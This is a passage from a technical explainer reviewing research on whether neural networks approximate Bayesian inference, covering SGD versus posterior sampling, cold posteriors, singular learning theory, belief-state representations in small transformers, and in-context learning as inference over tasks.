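The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 percent of the probability under both SGD and Bayesian sampling, and the two methods' probabilities for each function typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Functions found in both samples made up 97.7 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the Bayesian draws. Average test error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues found similar but sometimes looser correlations with other optimisers, with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and with a recurrent network on film reviews. They conclude that a network's bias towards functions that generalise well is mostly present before training, and that SGD adds smaller effects that depend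 on settings such as batch size.

The agreement is impressive, but the test was coarse. Every task had only two labels, the test sets had only 50 to 100 inputs, and the Bayesian calculation was approximate. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so much of the agreement may come from both methods tending to misclassify the same few images.

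### Cold posteriors

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found that averaging predictions over weights sampled from the posterior (T = 1) gave worse results than a single network trained with SGD. If SGD predicts well because it imitates the posterior, accurate posterior samples should predict at least as well. They used Langevin dynamics to sample weights for a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and for a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Lower temperatures improved the predictions. The image classifier improved markedly below T = 0.1 and still beat SGD at T = 0.0001, while the text classifier did best between about 0.01 and 0.2.

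A posterior with T below 1 is called a cold posterior. Setting T = 0.1 amounts to counting every training example ten times and narrowing the prior to match, which departs from Bayes' rule. Wenzel and colleagues checked their sampler for errors, but it passed their accuracy tests. On small artificial problems where T = 1 had to be best on average, it also gave the best results with their sampler. They suspected the prior instead. A random network drawn from it typically puts most images into the same few categories, but changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect.

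Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* HMC simulates a particle sliding over a landscape defined by the posterior and uses the whole training set at every step. It is accurate if it runs for long enough, but it takes an enormous amount of computation. The CIFAR-10 run used 512 specialised chips and as much computation as over 60 million ordinary training passes through the data. It produced 720 weight settings from three independent chains.

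The table gives results on normal test images and on corrupted ones, for example with added noise. Agreement is the percentage of images for which a method predicts the same label as the HMC average. In the HMC row, agreement is between one chain and the other two.

| Method | Accuracy, normal | Agreement, normal | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
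| 50 SGD networks, averaged | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% | 86.0% |

On normal images, the posterior average at T = 1 beat both a single network and an average of 50 networks. The average of 50 was also much closer to the posterior average than the single network was, which fits the view that repeated training runs act somewhat like posterior samples. The single network's distance from the posterior average does not conflict with the results of Mingard and colleagues, who compared single trained networks with single posterior draws, because one posterior draw would also often disagree with the average.

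On corrupted images, HMC lost 19 percentage points of accuracy and the single SGD network lost 12, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that SGD imitates the posterior. Averaging HMC's samples does not explain the difference, because Izmailov and colleagues found that individual samples were also less robust to many kinds of noise than networks trained with SGD. The two methods can thus favour functions that behave similarly on familiar inputs but differently on unfamiliar ones.

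Izmailov and colleagues traced the cold posterior effect mainly to data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and cropped versions of each image. The effect disappeared when they turned augmentation off in the code of Wenzel and colleagues. This is plausibly because augmentation adds evidence, while the formula for the posterior still counts each image once. On film reviews, the HMC sampler of Izmailov and colleagues did best at T = 1, contrary to the earlier result. But turning off augmentation also makes ordinary training less accurate. The SGD baseline of Wenzel and colleagues reached 92.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with augmentation, while HMC reached 89.6 percent without it, though the two setups differed in other ways.

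Later work found several causes. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of the three factors in its title separately. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect occurs only when the Bayesian posterior underfits the data, and that a sharper distribution then corrects for a poor choice of prior or likelihood. The effect also appears outside image classification. In *Priors Matter* (2025), networks that learned to play small arcade games did better at lower temperatures, over 50 runs at each of five temperatures. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that the effect depends on the architecture and that augmentation does not explain it in every model.

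Sampling now takes much less computation than it used to. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), who advocate its wider use, report in *Position* that it takes roughly as long as the ordinary training that precedes it. For an image classifier with 11.2 million weights, sampling reached 91 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 90 percent for an average of separately trained networks, and assigned higher probabilities to the correct labels. In one experiment they cite, researchers sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights of the language model Llama 3. The samples were better than SGD at detecting unfamiliar text (0.95 against 0.80, where 1 is perfect), but their loss on English text was higher (4.40 against 4.20). Most applications still involve only millions of weights, so direct evidence about the posteriors of large language models is scarce.

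### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, explains how a posterior can favour simple solutions without a prior designed to do so. It starts from the fact that many weight settings give the same function. Swapping two hidden units and their connections doesn't change the output. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. In the network that computes a × b × x, every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 gives the zero function, and these settings form two crossing lines on a graph of a against b. Classical statistics assumes that the best parameters are isolated points, which isn't true of such models.

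Singular learning theory measures the simplicity of a solution by its learning coefficient, λ. Near a solution, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. A lower λ means that more of the surrounding weight settings do almost equally well. For a single weight w with excess loss w², the region within ε of the minimum loss has a width proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For excess loss w⁴, λ = 1/4. When ε falls by a factor of 10,000, the region becomes 100 times narrower in the w² case but only 10 times narrower in the w⁴ case.

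Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply the theory to the structure that forms during training. The posterior probability of a region of weight space depends on its free energy, which for a region around a solution u is approximately

n × ℓ(u) + λ(u) × log n,

where ℓ(u) is the average loss on the n training examples. The region with the lower free energy has the higher posterior probability. Poor fit costs an amount proportional to n, while complexity costs an amount proportional only to log n, so a simple but less accurate solution can win while data are scarce and must eventually lose.

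Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 nats per example higher than a complex one and a learning coefficient lower by 10. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution is 10 nats worse on fit but 10 × log 1,000 = 69 nats better on complexity, so the posterior strongly favors it. With 100,000 examples, it is 1,000 nats worse on fit and only 115 nats better on complexity, so the posterior favors the complex solution. The change happens at about 9,100 examples. The prior over weights appears in neither of these two leading terms, so its exact shape should matter little in large samples. In the HMC experiments on film reviews, three differently shaped priors gave accuracies between 86.3 and 86.9 percent, and Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the architecture matters more.

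Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues see this as a reason to worry about AI safety. Even if the intended behaviour fits the training data best, training may settle on a simpler behaviour that fits almost as well but differs from the intended one in new situations. They also expect internal structure to form in stages, from simple to complex. For example, small language models first learn which words tend to follow each other and later learn to continue patterns that occurred earlier in the text.

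These theorems describe posteriors, but engineers train networks with SGD, which need not find the most probable weights. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept this but argue that the theory has still been a useful guide to experiments. They point to a 2025 study in which Carroll and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on regression problems. During training, these networks first approached a general solution with a low estimated learning coefficient, then moved to one that had memorised the training tasks and had a higher coefficient. The number of training steps played the role that the number of examples plays in the theory.

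This supports the analogy but does not establish it, because other mechanisms can also make networks learn simple things first. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues themselves cite an analysis showing that deep linear networks learn stronger patterns in the data earlier, which follows from the training dynamics without any posterior. A sharper test would use learning coefficients to predict when a network will switch between solutions, in a case where the Bayesian and training-dynamics explanations give different predictions.

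### From functions to activations

The posterior over weights helps to explain which of many functions with equal training loss a network is likely to compute, but even a perfect explanation would not tell us what the network's activations represent. Mingard and colleagues identified each function by its labels on test images, so two networks that produced the same labels counted as the same function even if their activations were entirely different. A learning coefficient measures how freely the weights can vary around a solution, not what the hidden units respond to.

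If one network predicts the vault's camera images by representing tampering and another makes the same predictions from learned associations, both have the same likelihood on the training set. Their relative posterior probability then depends on the prior and on how many nearby weight settings work equally well. These could make one kind of network more likely, but the calculation treats the weights only as numbers. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, argues similarly that in human learning, Bayes' rule changes the probabilities of hypotheses without explaining how the learner acquired the concepts in them. To find out whether a unit represents tampering, researchers have to compare its activity with what happened in the vault.

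## Beliefs about hidden states inside a network

To test whether a network's activations contain a posterior over hidden variables, researchers need to know the correct posterior, which nobody can compute for photographs or ordinary text. They therefore design small random processes and train networks to predict the output. Because they know the process, they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the hidden variables after each input, and then look for those probabilities in the activations.

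### Hidden Markov models

Most of these processes are hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is in one of a fixed set of hidden states. At each step it emits a visible token and then either changes state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. In the vault example, every night was independent of the others. If a stolen diamond stayed missing, whether the diamond was in the vault would be a hidden state that carried over from night to night, and earlier images would help predict later ones.

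Let η(i) be an observer's probability that the process is in state i, given the tokens so far, and let T_x(i, j) be the probability that a process in state i emits token x and moves to state j. The probability of seeing x and ending up in j is the sum over i of η(i) × T_x(i, j). Conditioning on x means dividing by the total probability of x:

new η(j) = [sum over i of η(i) × T_x(i, j)] / p(x), where p(x) is the sum of η(i) × T_x(i, j) over all i and j.

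The distribution η is the belief state. Repeating the multiplication for each token in a possible future gives the probability of that future. The calculation depends on past tokens only through η, so an observer who knows the belief state can forget the tokens that led to it without predicting any worse.

Suppose a process has two states, A and B, and stays in its current state with probability 0.9. It emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B, and otherwise emits a 0. An observer starts by giving each state probability 0.5 and sees a 1. The probability that the process was in A is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.727. The state may then change, so the probability that the process is now in A is 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682. The next token is a 1 with probability 0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3 = 0.641. If a 1 appears, the probability that the process was in A when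 it emitted that token rises to 0.851. If a 0 appears, it falls to 0.380.

In this process, the probability of a 1 is always 0.3 plus half the probability of A. The belief state can therefore be calculated from the output of any network that predicts correctly, so finding it in the activations would add little. A more informative test uses a process in which different belief states lead to the same next-token probabilities.

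### Same prediction, different belief

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit, in that order, forever. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle and sees 01 can be sure that the random bit comes next. After 10, it is equally likely that the 0 was the random bit and another 0 follows, or that the 1 was the random bit and another 1 follows. The next token is therefore a 1 with probability one half after either history. But if that token is a 0, the one after it must be a 0 if the history was 01 (giving 0100) and a 1 if the history was 10 (giving 1001).

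A network that carried forward only its next-token probabilities would fail one step later. For recurrent networks, which pass a fixed-size state from each step to the next, the best possible predictor provably must keep all information relevant to the whole future. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers much less obvious. A transformer has a list of numbers for each token position, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. An attention layer adds a weighted sum of vectors from the current and earlier positions. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. A transformer can thus go back to the original tokens at every step, and experiments are needed to determine whether it also stores a belief state.

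### Belief-state geometry

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream, on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's own token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

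A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, called the probability simplex. Each corner represents certainty about one state. Every new token moves the point. For example, an observer who is certain of state 2 and then sees the token of state 1 should give the three states probabilities of 0.374, 0.593 and 0.033. Wherever the point was before, the token of state 1 moves it into a smaller triangle with a corner close to certainty about state 1. The other two tokens move it into two other small triangles, and with each further token the whole pattern repeats at a smaller scale inside all three. Plotting the beliefs after all possible sequences gives a fractal, which the researchers could calculate before looking inside the network.

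They recorded the 64 activations for every possible input and used linear regression to find the weighted sums that best matched the three correct probabilities. The result closely resembled the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0004. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When they fitted the regression to only 20 percent of the inputs, the pattern also appeared for the other 80 percent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle, so it could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary activations.

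Next-token probabilities nearly determine the belief in Mess3, so Shai and colleagues also trained a network on a process with two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ. After the first random bit, the second is a coin toss whatever the first was, but an observer has to remember the first to predict the third. The process has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the belief states accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-token probabilities accounted for only 31 percent.

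The regression could recover these belief states only from all layers together, not from any single layer. Shai and colleagues expected the final layer to lose some of them, because it needs only the next-token probabilities. Combining layers also makes a good fit easier to find, because it gives the regression at least four times as many inputs. Accurate prediction does not require a linear representation, since a hackathon participant had set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the same task perfectly without one.

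Running the regression requires specifying the hidden states, and infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. Shai and colleagues expect networks to represent beliefs about the states of the smallest such model. They say they tested only whether these beliefs are present, not whether the network uses them to update its beliefs.

### Updates through attention

Bayesian updating is sequential, because each belief depends on the one before. A transformer layer processes all positions at once, so the attention layer at position five cannot use that same layer's result at position four. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked what a single attention layer can do instead. It can add up separate contributions from the tokens, which suggests a constrained version of the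 update:

constrained belief = π + sum over tokens so far of [p(current state | that token alone) − π].

π is the long-run distribution over the hidden states, which is the best guess before any token arrives. Each token adds the correction that would be right if it were the only token. In the two-state example, the estimate starts at 0.5, and observing a 1 adds 0.227. This correction is multiplied by 0.8 at each further step because the state may have changed.

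| Tokens seen | Exact probability of A | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| 1, 1 | 0.851 | 0.909 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.905 | 1.055 |

The sum overshoots because each correction leaves out the evidence from the other tokens, and after three 1s the sum is no longer a probability. Something after the attention layer has to adjust it.

Piotrowski and colleagues found this division of work in one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. The activations after attention formed a fractal, but the fractal of correct beliefs appeared only after the MLP. If x is the probability of moving from one state to each of the others, a token's influence on the belief should be multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step. With x = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, so a token three steps further back should count about a sixth as much. The trained attention weights followed this curve closely and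 hardly depended on which tokens were present. The theory also predicted the vectors that attention adds for each token. When x is above one third, the factor is negative, so a token's influence alternates in sign. Attention weights cannot do this because they are never negative. Piotrowski and colleagues report that networks handle such cases by combining several attention heads, each of which computes a separate weighted sum.

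This is better evidence for Bayesian inference than a regression on the final layer, because the theory also predicts the errors of an intermediate step. A network that computed the right answers by an unrelated method would be unlikely to produce that particular wrong fractal.

### Evidence about a common cause

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, studied inference from effects to a cause, using data in which position carries less information. Their data consist of groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol gives the value of a parent variable, which is plus or minus with equal probability. The other two give the values of child variables, each of which matches the parent with probability p. If both children come first, predicting the last symbol means inferring the parent from its effects.

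The evidence is easiest to follow as log odds. With p = 0.8, each positive child raises the log odds that the parent is positive by λ = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Two positive children raise them by 2λ, giving odds of 16:1 and a probability of 0.941. Two children that disagree cancel out and leave the probability at 0.5.

The data mixed three sets of symbols with different values of p. For one set, training never rewarded the network for predicting the parent after both children, so the researchers could test whether it applied what it had learned from the other sets. They trained 45 models with only 4,051 weights each, 15 for each choice of the held-out set.

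After attention, one direction in the activations carried the evidence about the parent. Mohammadpour and Franke call the position along it a belief coordinate. This coordinate was positive, negative or zero, but it did not distinguish one positive child from two, because attention roughly averaged the two tokens' vectors. Layer normalisation, which divides the activations by their overall size before the output, supplied most of the extra strength that a second agreeing child should add. Averaging two different vectors partly cancels them, so the part of the activations that identifies the variables shrinks when a second variable appears. Dividing by the smaller overall size then enlarges the belief coordinate. In the held-out set, the activations shrank only 67 percent as much as in the others, and the log odds after two agreeing children fell short of 2λ. The models' predictions there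 were still far better than a random baseline.

To test whether the network used the belief coordinate, the researchers changed it directly and measured the network's predictions for the parent and an unseen child. If the child matches the parent with probability p = 0.8 and the parent is positive with probability 0.8, the child should be positive with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. As the edits changed the network's probability for the parent, its probability for the unseen child changed almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. The coordinate controlled both predictions, as a belief about their common cause should.

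However, the parent is not fully latent, because its symbol appears in every group. Training therefore rewards the network for predicting it, much as the guard's morning records would in the vault example. Mohammadpour and Franke leave variables that never appear in the data to future work.

### Separate beliefs about interacting agents

In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) investigated when a network can track several hidden variables without storing their full joint distribution. They trained a transformer to predict the tokens emitted by two agents, each a small random process that receives a token, emits one and updates a hidden state. The agents take turns in a feedback loop, each receiving the token the other just emitted.

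Ehrlich and colleagues prove that an observer who sees all the tokens can keep a separate belief about each agent if the beliefs start out independent. Each agent's hidden state affects the other only through visible tokens, so the observer always knows what each agent received and can update the two beliefs separately. Suppose one agent has three states and the other has two states and two possible tokens. The observer also has to remember the second agent's latest token, so the joint belief has 3 × 2 × 2 − 1 = 11 free numbers, while the two separate beliefs have 2 + 3 = 5 in total.

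Keeping a separate belief about each agent saves more numbers as the number of agents grows. In one experiment, between two and five agents passed tokens around a circle, as in the game of telephone. A full joint belief about five agents has 59,048 free numbers, while the separate beliefs have 40 in total. The transformers' residual streams had only 120 numbers per position, so they could not have stored an arbitrary joint belief in linear form. Ehrlich and colleagues counted the independent directions needed to capture 95 percent of the variation in the activations. With three or more agents, the count was within one of the number expected for separate beliefs. Joint beliefs about five agents would have needed 124 directions, about 11 times as many.

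Hiding one agent's tokens removes this advantage. The visible token then depends on both the hidden state of the agent that emitted it and the unseen token that agent received. Evidence for one explanation counts against the other, as with the burglary and the earthquake, so the beliefs can no longer be updated separately. In a process designed to show this, an ideal observer needed 22 directions when one agent's tokens were hidden, up from 8. In trained networks, the average rose from 16 to 27 or 28, depending on which agent's tokens were hidden, even though the networks trained with hidden tokens received less information. The increase appeared in all ten comparisons, but not when the researchers lowered the share of variation that the directions had to explain to 80 percent.

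Separate representations do not show that the data came from separate agents. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two streams of tokens can be described as two agents in a feedback loop. This description saves space only if the agents are simple.

### What a linear fit proves

A probe, a simple model trained to read a variable off a network's activations, can reach a high R² even when the network only copies its input. In the two-state example, there are four possible histories of two tokens. When these are weighted by their probabilities, the last token alone explains 73 percent of the variance in the exact belief about the state that emitted that token. A weighted sum of the two tokens explains 99.7 percent, so a probe could recover the belief almost perfectly from any network that copied both tokens.

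Ehrlich and colleagues measured how much this matters by fitting probes to networks before training. In one arrangement of the two-agent loop, probes reached an R² of at least 0.83 for both agents before training and at least 0.998 after it. Reporting only the second figure would attribute to training much of what the probes could already decode from the untrained network. The change in unexplained variance is more informative, since it fell from as much as 17 percent to 0.2 percent or less. Across their runs, training reduced unexplained variance by a factor of 40 to 280.

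An untrained network can do so well because random weights still pass on much of the input, and the sequences had only eight tokens. Shuffling the beliefs among the inputs does not reveal this problem, because probes for shuffled beliefs had an R² near zero throughout training, even at the start, when probes for the true beliefs already did well. The shuffling test of Shai and colleagues has the same limitation, but they also followed the fractal through training, which separates what training adds from what was already there.

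A probe can do much better than the untrained baseline even if the network does not use what the probe finds. To test whether the network uses its belief about an agent, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced that belief with one from a different sequence, an operation they call belief patching. They edited the activations after the last layer and left the belief about the other agent unchanged. They then compared the network's next-token probabilities with those that Bayes' rule gives for the edited pair of beliefs. In the main experiment, the edit closed about 98 percent of the gap between the original prediction and the Bayesian one. Partial edits produced intermediate predictions, which is evidence against the network relying on a stored list of answers for familiar beliefs.

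The method worked only when the researchers fitted a model from beliefs to activations and used it to make the edit. Reversing the probe did not work reliably. The researchers suggest that probes sometimes pick up minor directions in the activations that mirror the belief but have little effect on the output, so an accurate probe can still identify the wrong part of the network to edit.

Patching also failed for some processes. In two loops that included a simple two-state process called sns, edits closed between 69 and 90 percent of the gap in three of four cases. In the fourth, the edit moved the output further from the target, for a score of −41 percent. Ehrlich and colleagues do not know why.

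Because the edit comes after the last layer, its success shows that the output depends on the belief, but not that the network computes each belief from the previous one, as the update rule does. A transformer could instead recompute each belief from the whole sequence, and the attention patterns that Piotrowski and colleagues found suggest that small transformers do something like this.

### Training for belief states directly

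In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) propose training transformers to store information they would otherwise look up again. They note that ordinary next-token training does not guarantee that a transformer's final activations at each position summarise the past. During training, they add a small second network that uses the transformer's final activations at one position and the next token to predict its final activations at the next position. The loss penalises prediction errors and is used to update both networks.

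If both parts of the objective reach their optimum, the activations at each position provably contain everything in the past that is relevant to the future. For example, in the repeating process of 0, 1 and a random bit, the next-token probabilities are the same after 01 and after 10, but the activations must differ. If they were the same and a 0 came next, the second network would have to predict the same new activations in both cases. But the new activations must differ, because they have to predict a 0 after 010 and a 1 after 100.

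Teoh and colleagues call any such summary a belief state. This definition is weaker than requiring a posterior over hidden states, because a complete copy of the past would also satisfy it. The theorem does not guarantee a compact summary, so compactness has to be checked by experiment.

One check used taxi routes in Manhattan, where a good summary would record the current intersection and the destination but not the route so far. Ordinary training and next-latent prediction both produced models whose predicted turns were always legal. When two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the model with ordinary training gave identical continuations in 65 percent of cases, compared with 71 percent for the model trained with next-latent prediction. Next-latent prediction also reduced a measure of the number of dimensions in the activations from 160 to 53. Training a model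 to predict several tokens at once reduced this measure almost as much, to 58, but did not make continuations more consistent (64 percent).

The benefits were clearer on tasks that require planning. In a puzzle where the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, accuracy rose from 33.1 percent with ordinary training to 54.8 percent when the second network predicted one step ahead. When it predicted eight steps ahead, accuracy reached 58.7 percent, slightly above the 57.3 percent of a model trained to predict several tokens at once. On short children's stories, probes predicted words up to 20 tokens ahead better from the activations of next-latent models than from those of any other model compared.

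### From synthetic processes to language

The studies that compared activations with exact beliefs used very small systems. Shai and colleagues used systems with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas large language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. Any text can in principle be described as the output of a hidden Markov model, but the model may need infinitely many states. These states would also have to encode lasting facts about a text, such as who wrote it or which task a prompt contains. The full set of beliefs would have far more dimensions than a residual stream, so a language model could represent only a compressed version, for example as separate beliefs about loosely connected parts of the world.

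Shai and colleagues point out that the same problem arises for board games, where researchers have found representations of the board but cannot fit the full set of possible beliefs into the activations. Ehrlich and colleagues limit their claims to small transformers trained on synthetic data. They think the key next step is to develop methods for finding beliefs without knowing the correct answer in advance. Mohammadpour and Franke likewise say that their results do not transfer directly to large models.

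Teoh and colleagues trained the largest language models in these studies, with 1.3 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of web text. Their best next-latent model averaged 59.21 percent on eight standard tests, against 58.82 percent for ordinary training, but the gain was not consistent across tests, and the model was slightly worse at predicting the next token. Its second network could draft several tokens in a row for the main model to check. On passages from books, the main model accepted an average of 4.86 tokens per draft, although training had covered only two steps. The activations therefore carried usable information about several future tokens. Nobody knows the correct posterior over the hidden causes of web text, so these experiments could not test whether that information took the form of beliefs about those causes.

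## Learning from examples in the prompt as inference

A language model often does a task better when its prompt contains examples of it, which is called in-context learning. For example, after a few English words paired with their French translations, the model will probably translate the next word, although its weights have not changed. In the probabilistic account, the task is a hidden variable and the examples are evidence about it. This evidence accumulates because the task usually stays the same throughout a prompt, whereas the hidden state of a Markov model can change at every token.

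### Two coins

Suppose each training sequence records the tosses of one of two coins. The first lands heads with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4. The coins are equally common, and nothing else in the sequence identifies the coin. Before the first toss, the probability of heads is 0.6. Two heads in a row have probability 0.64 with the first coin and 0.16 with the second, so after two heads the posterior probability of the first coin is 0.8. The next toss lands heads with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72.

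The same calculation works for any mixture of tasks. As in the earlier formula for a hidden variable in text, the ideal prediction is the average of each task's prediction, weighted by that task's posterior probability given the examples in the prompt.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, prove that this prediction minimises the expected cross-entropy when training draws a task at random and then draws examples from it. The proof applies the earlier result about cross-entropy, treating the prompt as part of the input. In the coin example, a network that always predicts 0.6 has an average loss of 0.673 nats per toss, compared with 0.587 for a network that has identified the coin.

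Agarwal and colleagues stress that the posterior in their proof is over the task, not the weights. An output of 0.72 does not prove that the network represents the two coins, because a table with one entry for each combination of head and tail counts would give the same output.

### From coins to documents

In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026), Dalal, Misra and Parekh credit Xie and colleagues with the first theoretical framework of this kind, published in 2021. In Xie and colleagues' model, every training document comes from a hidden Markov model, and a latent concept, such as a topic and format, sets its transition probabilities. A prompt strings together short, independent examples that share one concept, so its text jumps abruptly from one example to the next, unlike that of an ordinary document.

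Xie and colleagues prove that, as the number of examples grows, the most probable answer under the training distribution becomes the most probable answer under the prompt's concept. They assume that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept occurs in it. On average, each example must also provide more evidence against every wrong concept than the abrupt jumps between examples can cancel. The theorem explains why a good model of documents should also learn from unusual-looking prompts, but it does not show that any particular transformer has learned the distribution well enough.

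Prior-data fitted networks turn the idea into a method. A programmer generates artificial datasets from a chosen prior and trains a transformer to predict some labels in each dataset from the others. A user then gives the trained network a real dataset as its prompt to get predictions. For coins, the programmer would generate each dataset by choosing a bias and simulating some tosses. The trained network would then make approximately Bayesian predictions about a real coin without anyone calculating a posterior. Choosing the artificial datasets amounts to choosing the prior, so the predictions can be poor if none of those datasets resembles the real one.

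### Tests against exact posteriors

Agarwal and colleagues tested how closely trained networks approach ideal Bayesian inference. They built artificial tasks, which they call Bayesian wind tunnels, where researchers can calculate the exact answer at every step and there are far too many possible cases for a network to memorise.

In one task, each sequence uses a new random one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols onto themselves. The network sees inputs with their outputs and has to predict each new output. An ideal observer rules out the outputs already used and divides the probability evenly among the rest. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, falls from log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits at the first prediction to 2 bits when four outputs remain. On 2,000 new mappings, out of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible ones, a transformer with 2.67 million weights matched the ideal entropy to within 0.003 bits on average. A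 multilayer perceptron of almost the same size, which received the whole context as one long input, was off by 1.85 bits.

The second task uses hidden Markov models with five states and five symbols. Every sequence comes from a new model, and the network receives that model's probabilities at the start. The transformer's average error on this task was 0.000075 bits, compared with about 0.4 bits for the perceptron. Two distributions can have the same entropy and still differ, so the researchers also compared the full distributions. The average KL divergence between the transformer and the exact answer was about 0.0008 nats for new inputs in the mapping task and 0.0001 nats for the Markov models.

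The transformer was trained on sequences of 20 observations, but its error was still only 0.029 bits on sequences of 50. Removing attention from the top two layers of a variant hardly affected its predictions at the training length (0.0016 bits) but made them much worse at 50 (1.79 bits). A model can therefore predict almost perfectly at the training length using a procedure that fails on longer sequences.

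Agarwal and colleagues then compared four types of network and added a recall task, in which the network is given 16 pairs of symbols and has to produce the second symbol of a pair when given the first. An LSTM is an older kind of recurrent network, and Mamba is a newer one in which each input helps determine how the stored state changes.

| Network | Mapping, error in bits | Markov model, error in bits | Recall, accuracy |
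|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

The researchers explain the pattern by what each task requires. The mapping task requires only a growing record of used outputs, the Markov models require updating beliefs as the hidden state changes, and recall requires looking up a stored item by its content. This explanation is plausible, but the transformer in the table made errors about 650 times as large on the Markov models as the tuned transformer described above, which had nearly the same number of weights. Differences in design and training affect the results so much that Mamba's lead over the transformer may not mean much. The failures of the LSTM and the perceptron are much larger, though Agarwal and colleagues attribute the LSTM's failures to both its architecture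 and the training procedure they used.

### Choosing between kinds of rule

In the mapping task, every sequence follows the same kind of rule. Dalal and colleagues made the kind of rule uncertain too. Half of their sequences came from rotations of the numbers 0 to 15, which add a fixed amount to every number and wrap around after 15. The other half came from arbitrary one-to-one mappings. Any first pair of numbers fits some rotation, so it provides no evidence about which kind of rule applies. If the second pair fits the same rotation, the odds in favour of a rotation rise to 15:1, because an arbitrary mapping would have produced that output with probability 1/15. A third matching pair raises them to 210:1.

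A transformer with 2.8 million weights came within 0.12 bits of the ideal entropy, and one with 152 million came within 0.005 bits. Dalal and colleagues then replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols, changed the symbols' meanings from one sequence to the next, and supplied a key at the start of each. The small model's error rose to 1.28 bits, and a model with 316 million weights did little better, at 1.17 bits. When the arbitrary symbols kept the same meanings across sequences, the error was only 0.009 bits.

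Relabelling does not change Bayes' rule, so an ideal observer who could read the key would have done equally well in all three versions. Networks could learn to read the key, since one trained only to translate symbols back into numbers reached 100 percent accuracy. But another, trained to translate a symbol and then add to it, was right only 18.6 percent of the time. The networks failed to learn how to combine the two steps, even though at least one of them was easy on its own.

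Changing the symbols did not increase the error when the rule required no arithmetic. For mappings that swap symbols in pairs, the network only has to detect that the current input appeared earlier as an output. Its error was 0.011 bits with numbers and 0.009 with changing symbols. The networks failed to learn rules of the form ax + b even when the tokens were ordinary numbers. The error was 1.11 bits with 2.8 million weights and 1.12 with 25 million. Dalal and colleagues did not try the longer training or the easier early examples that they had used for rotations, so these rules may still be learnable.

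The theorem about cross-entropy identifies the best possible predictions, but gradient descent can end up far from them even in a small problem with unlimited training data. Commercial language models, which had no special training on the swapping rule, had entropy errors between 0.55 and 1.07 bits, much worse than the small transformer trained on that task. As they saw more pairs, their uncertainty fell and their implied probability of the rule moved in the right direction, but that probability was wrong by 0.18 on average for GPT-4o and by 0.50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are rough estimates, based on a few reported token probabilities or on 20 sampled answers per question, and both models are now old.

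### How much training the ideal requires

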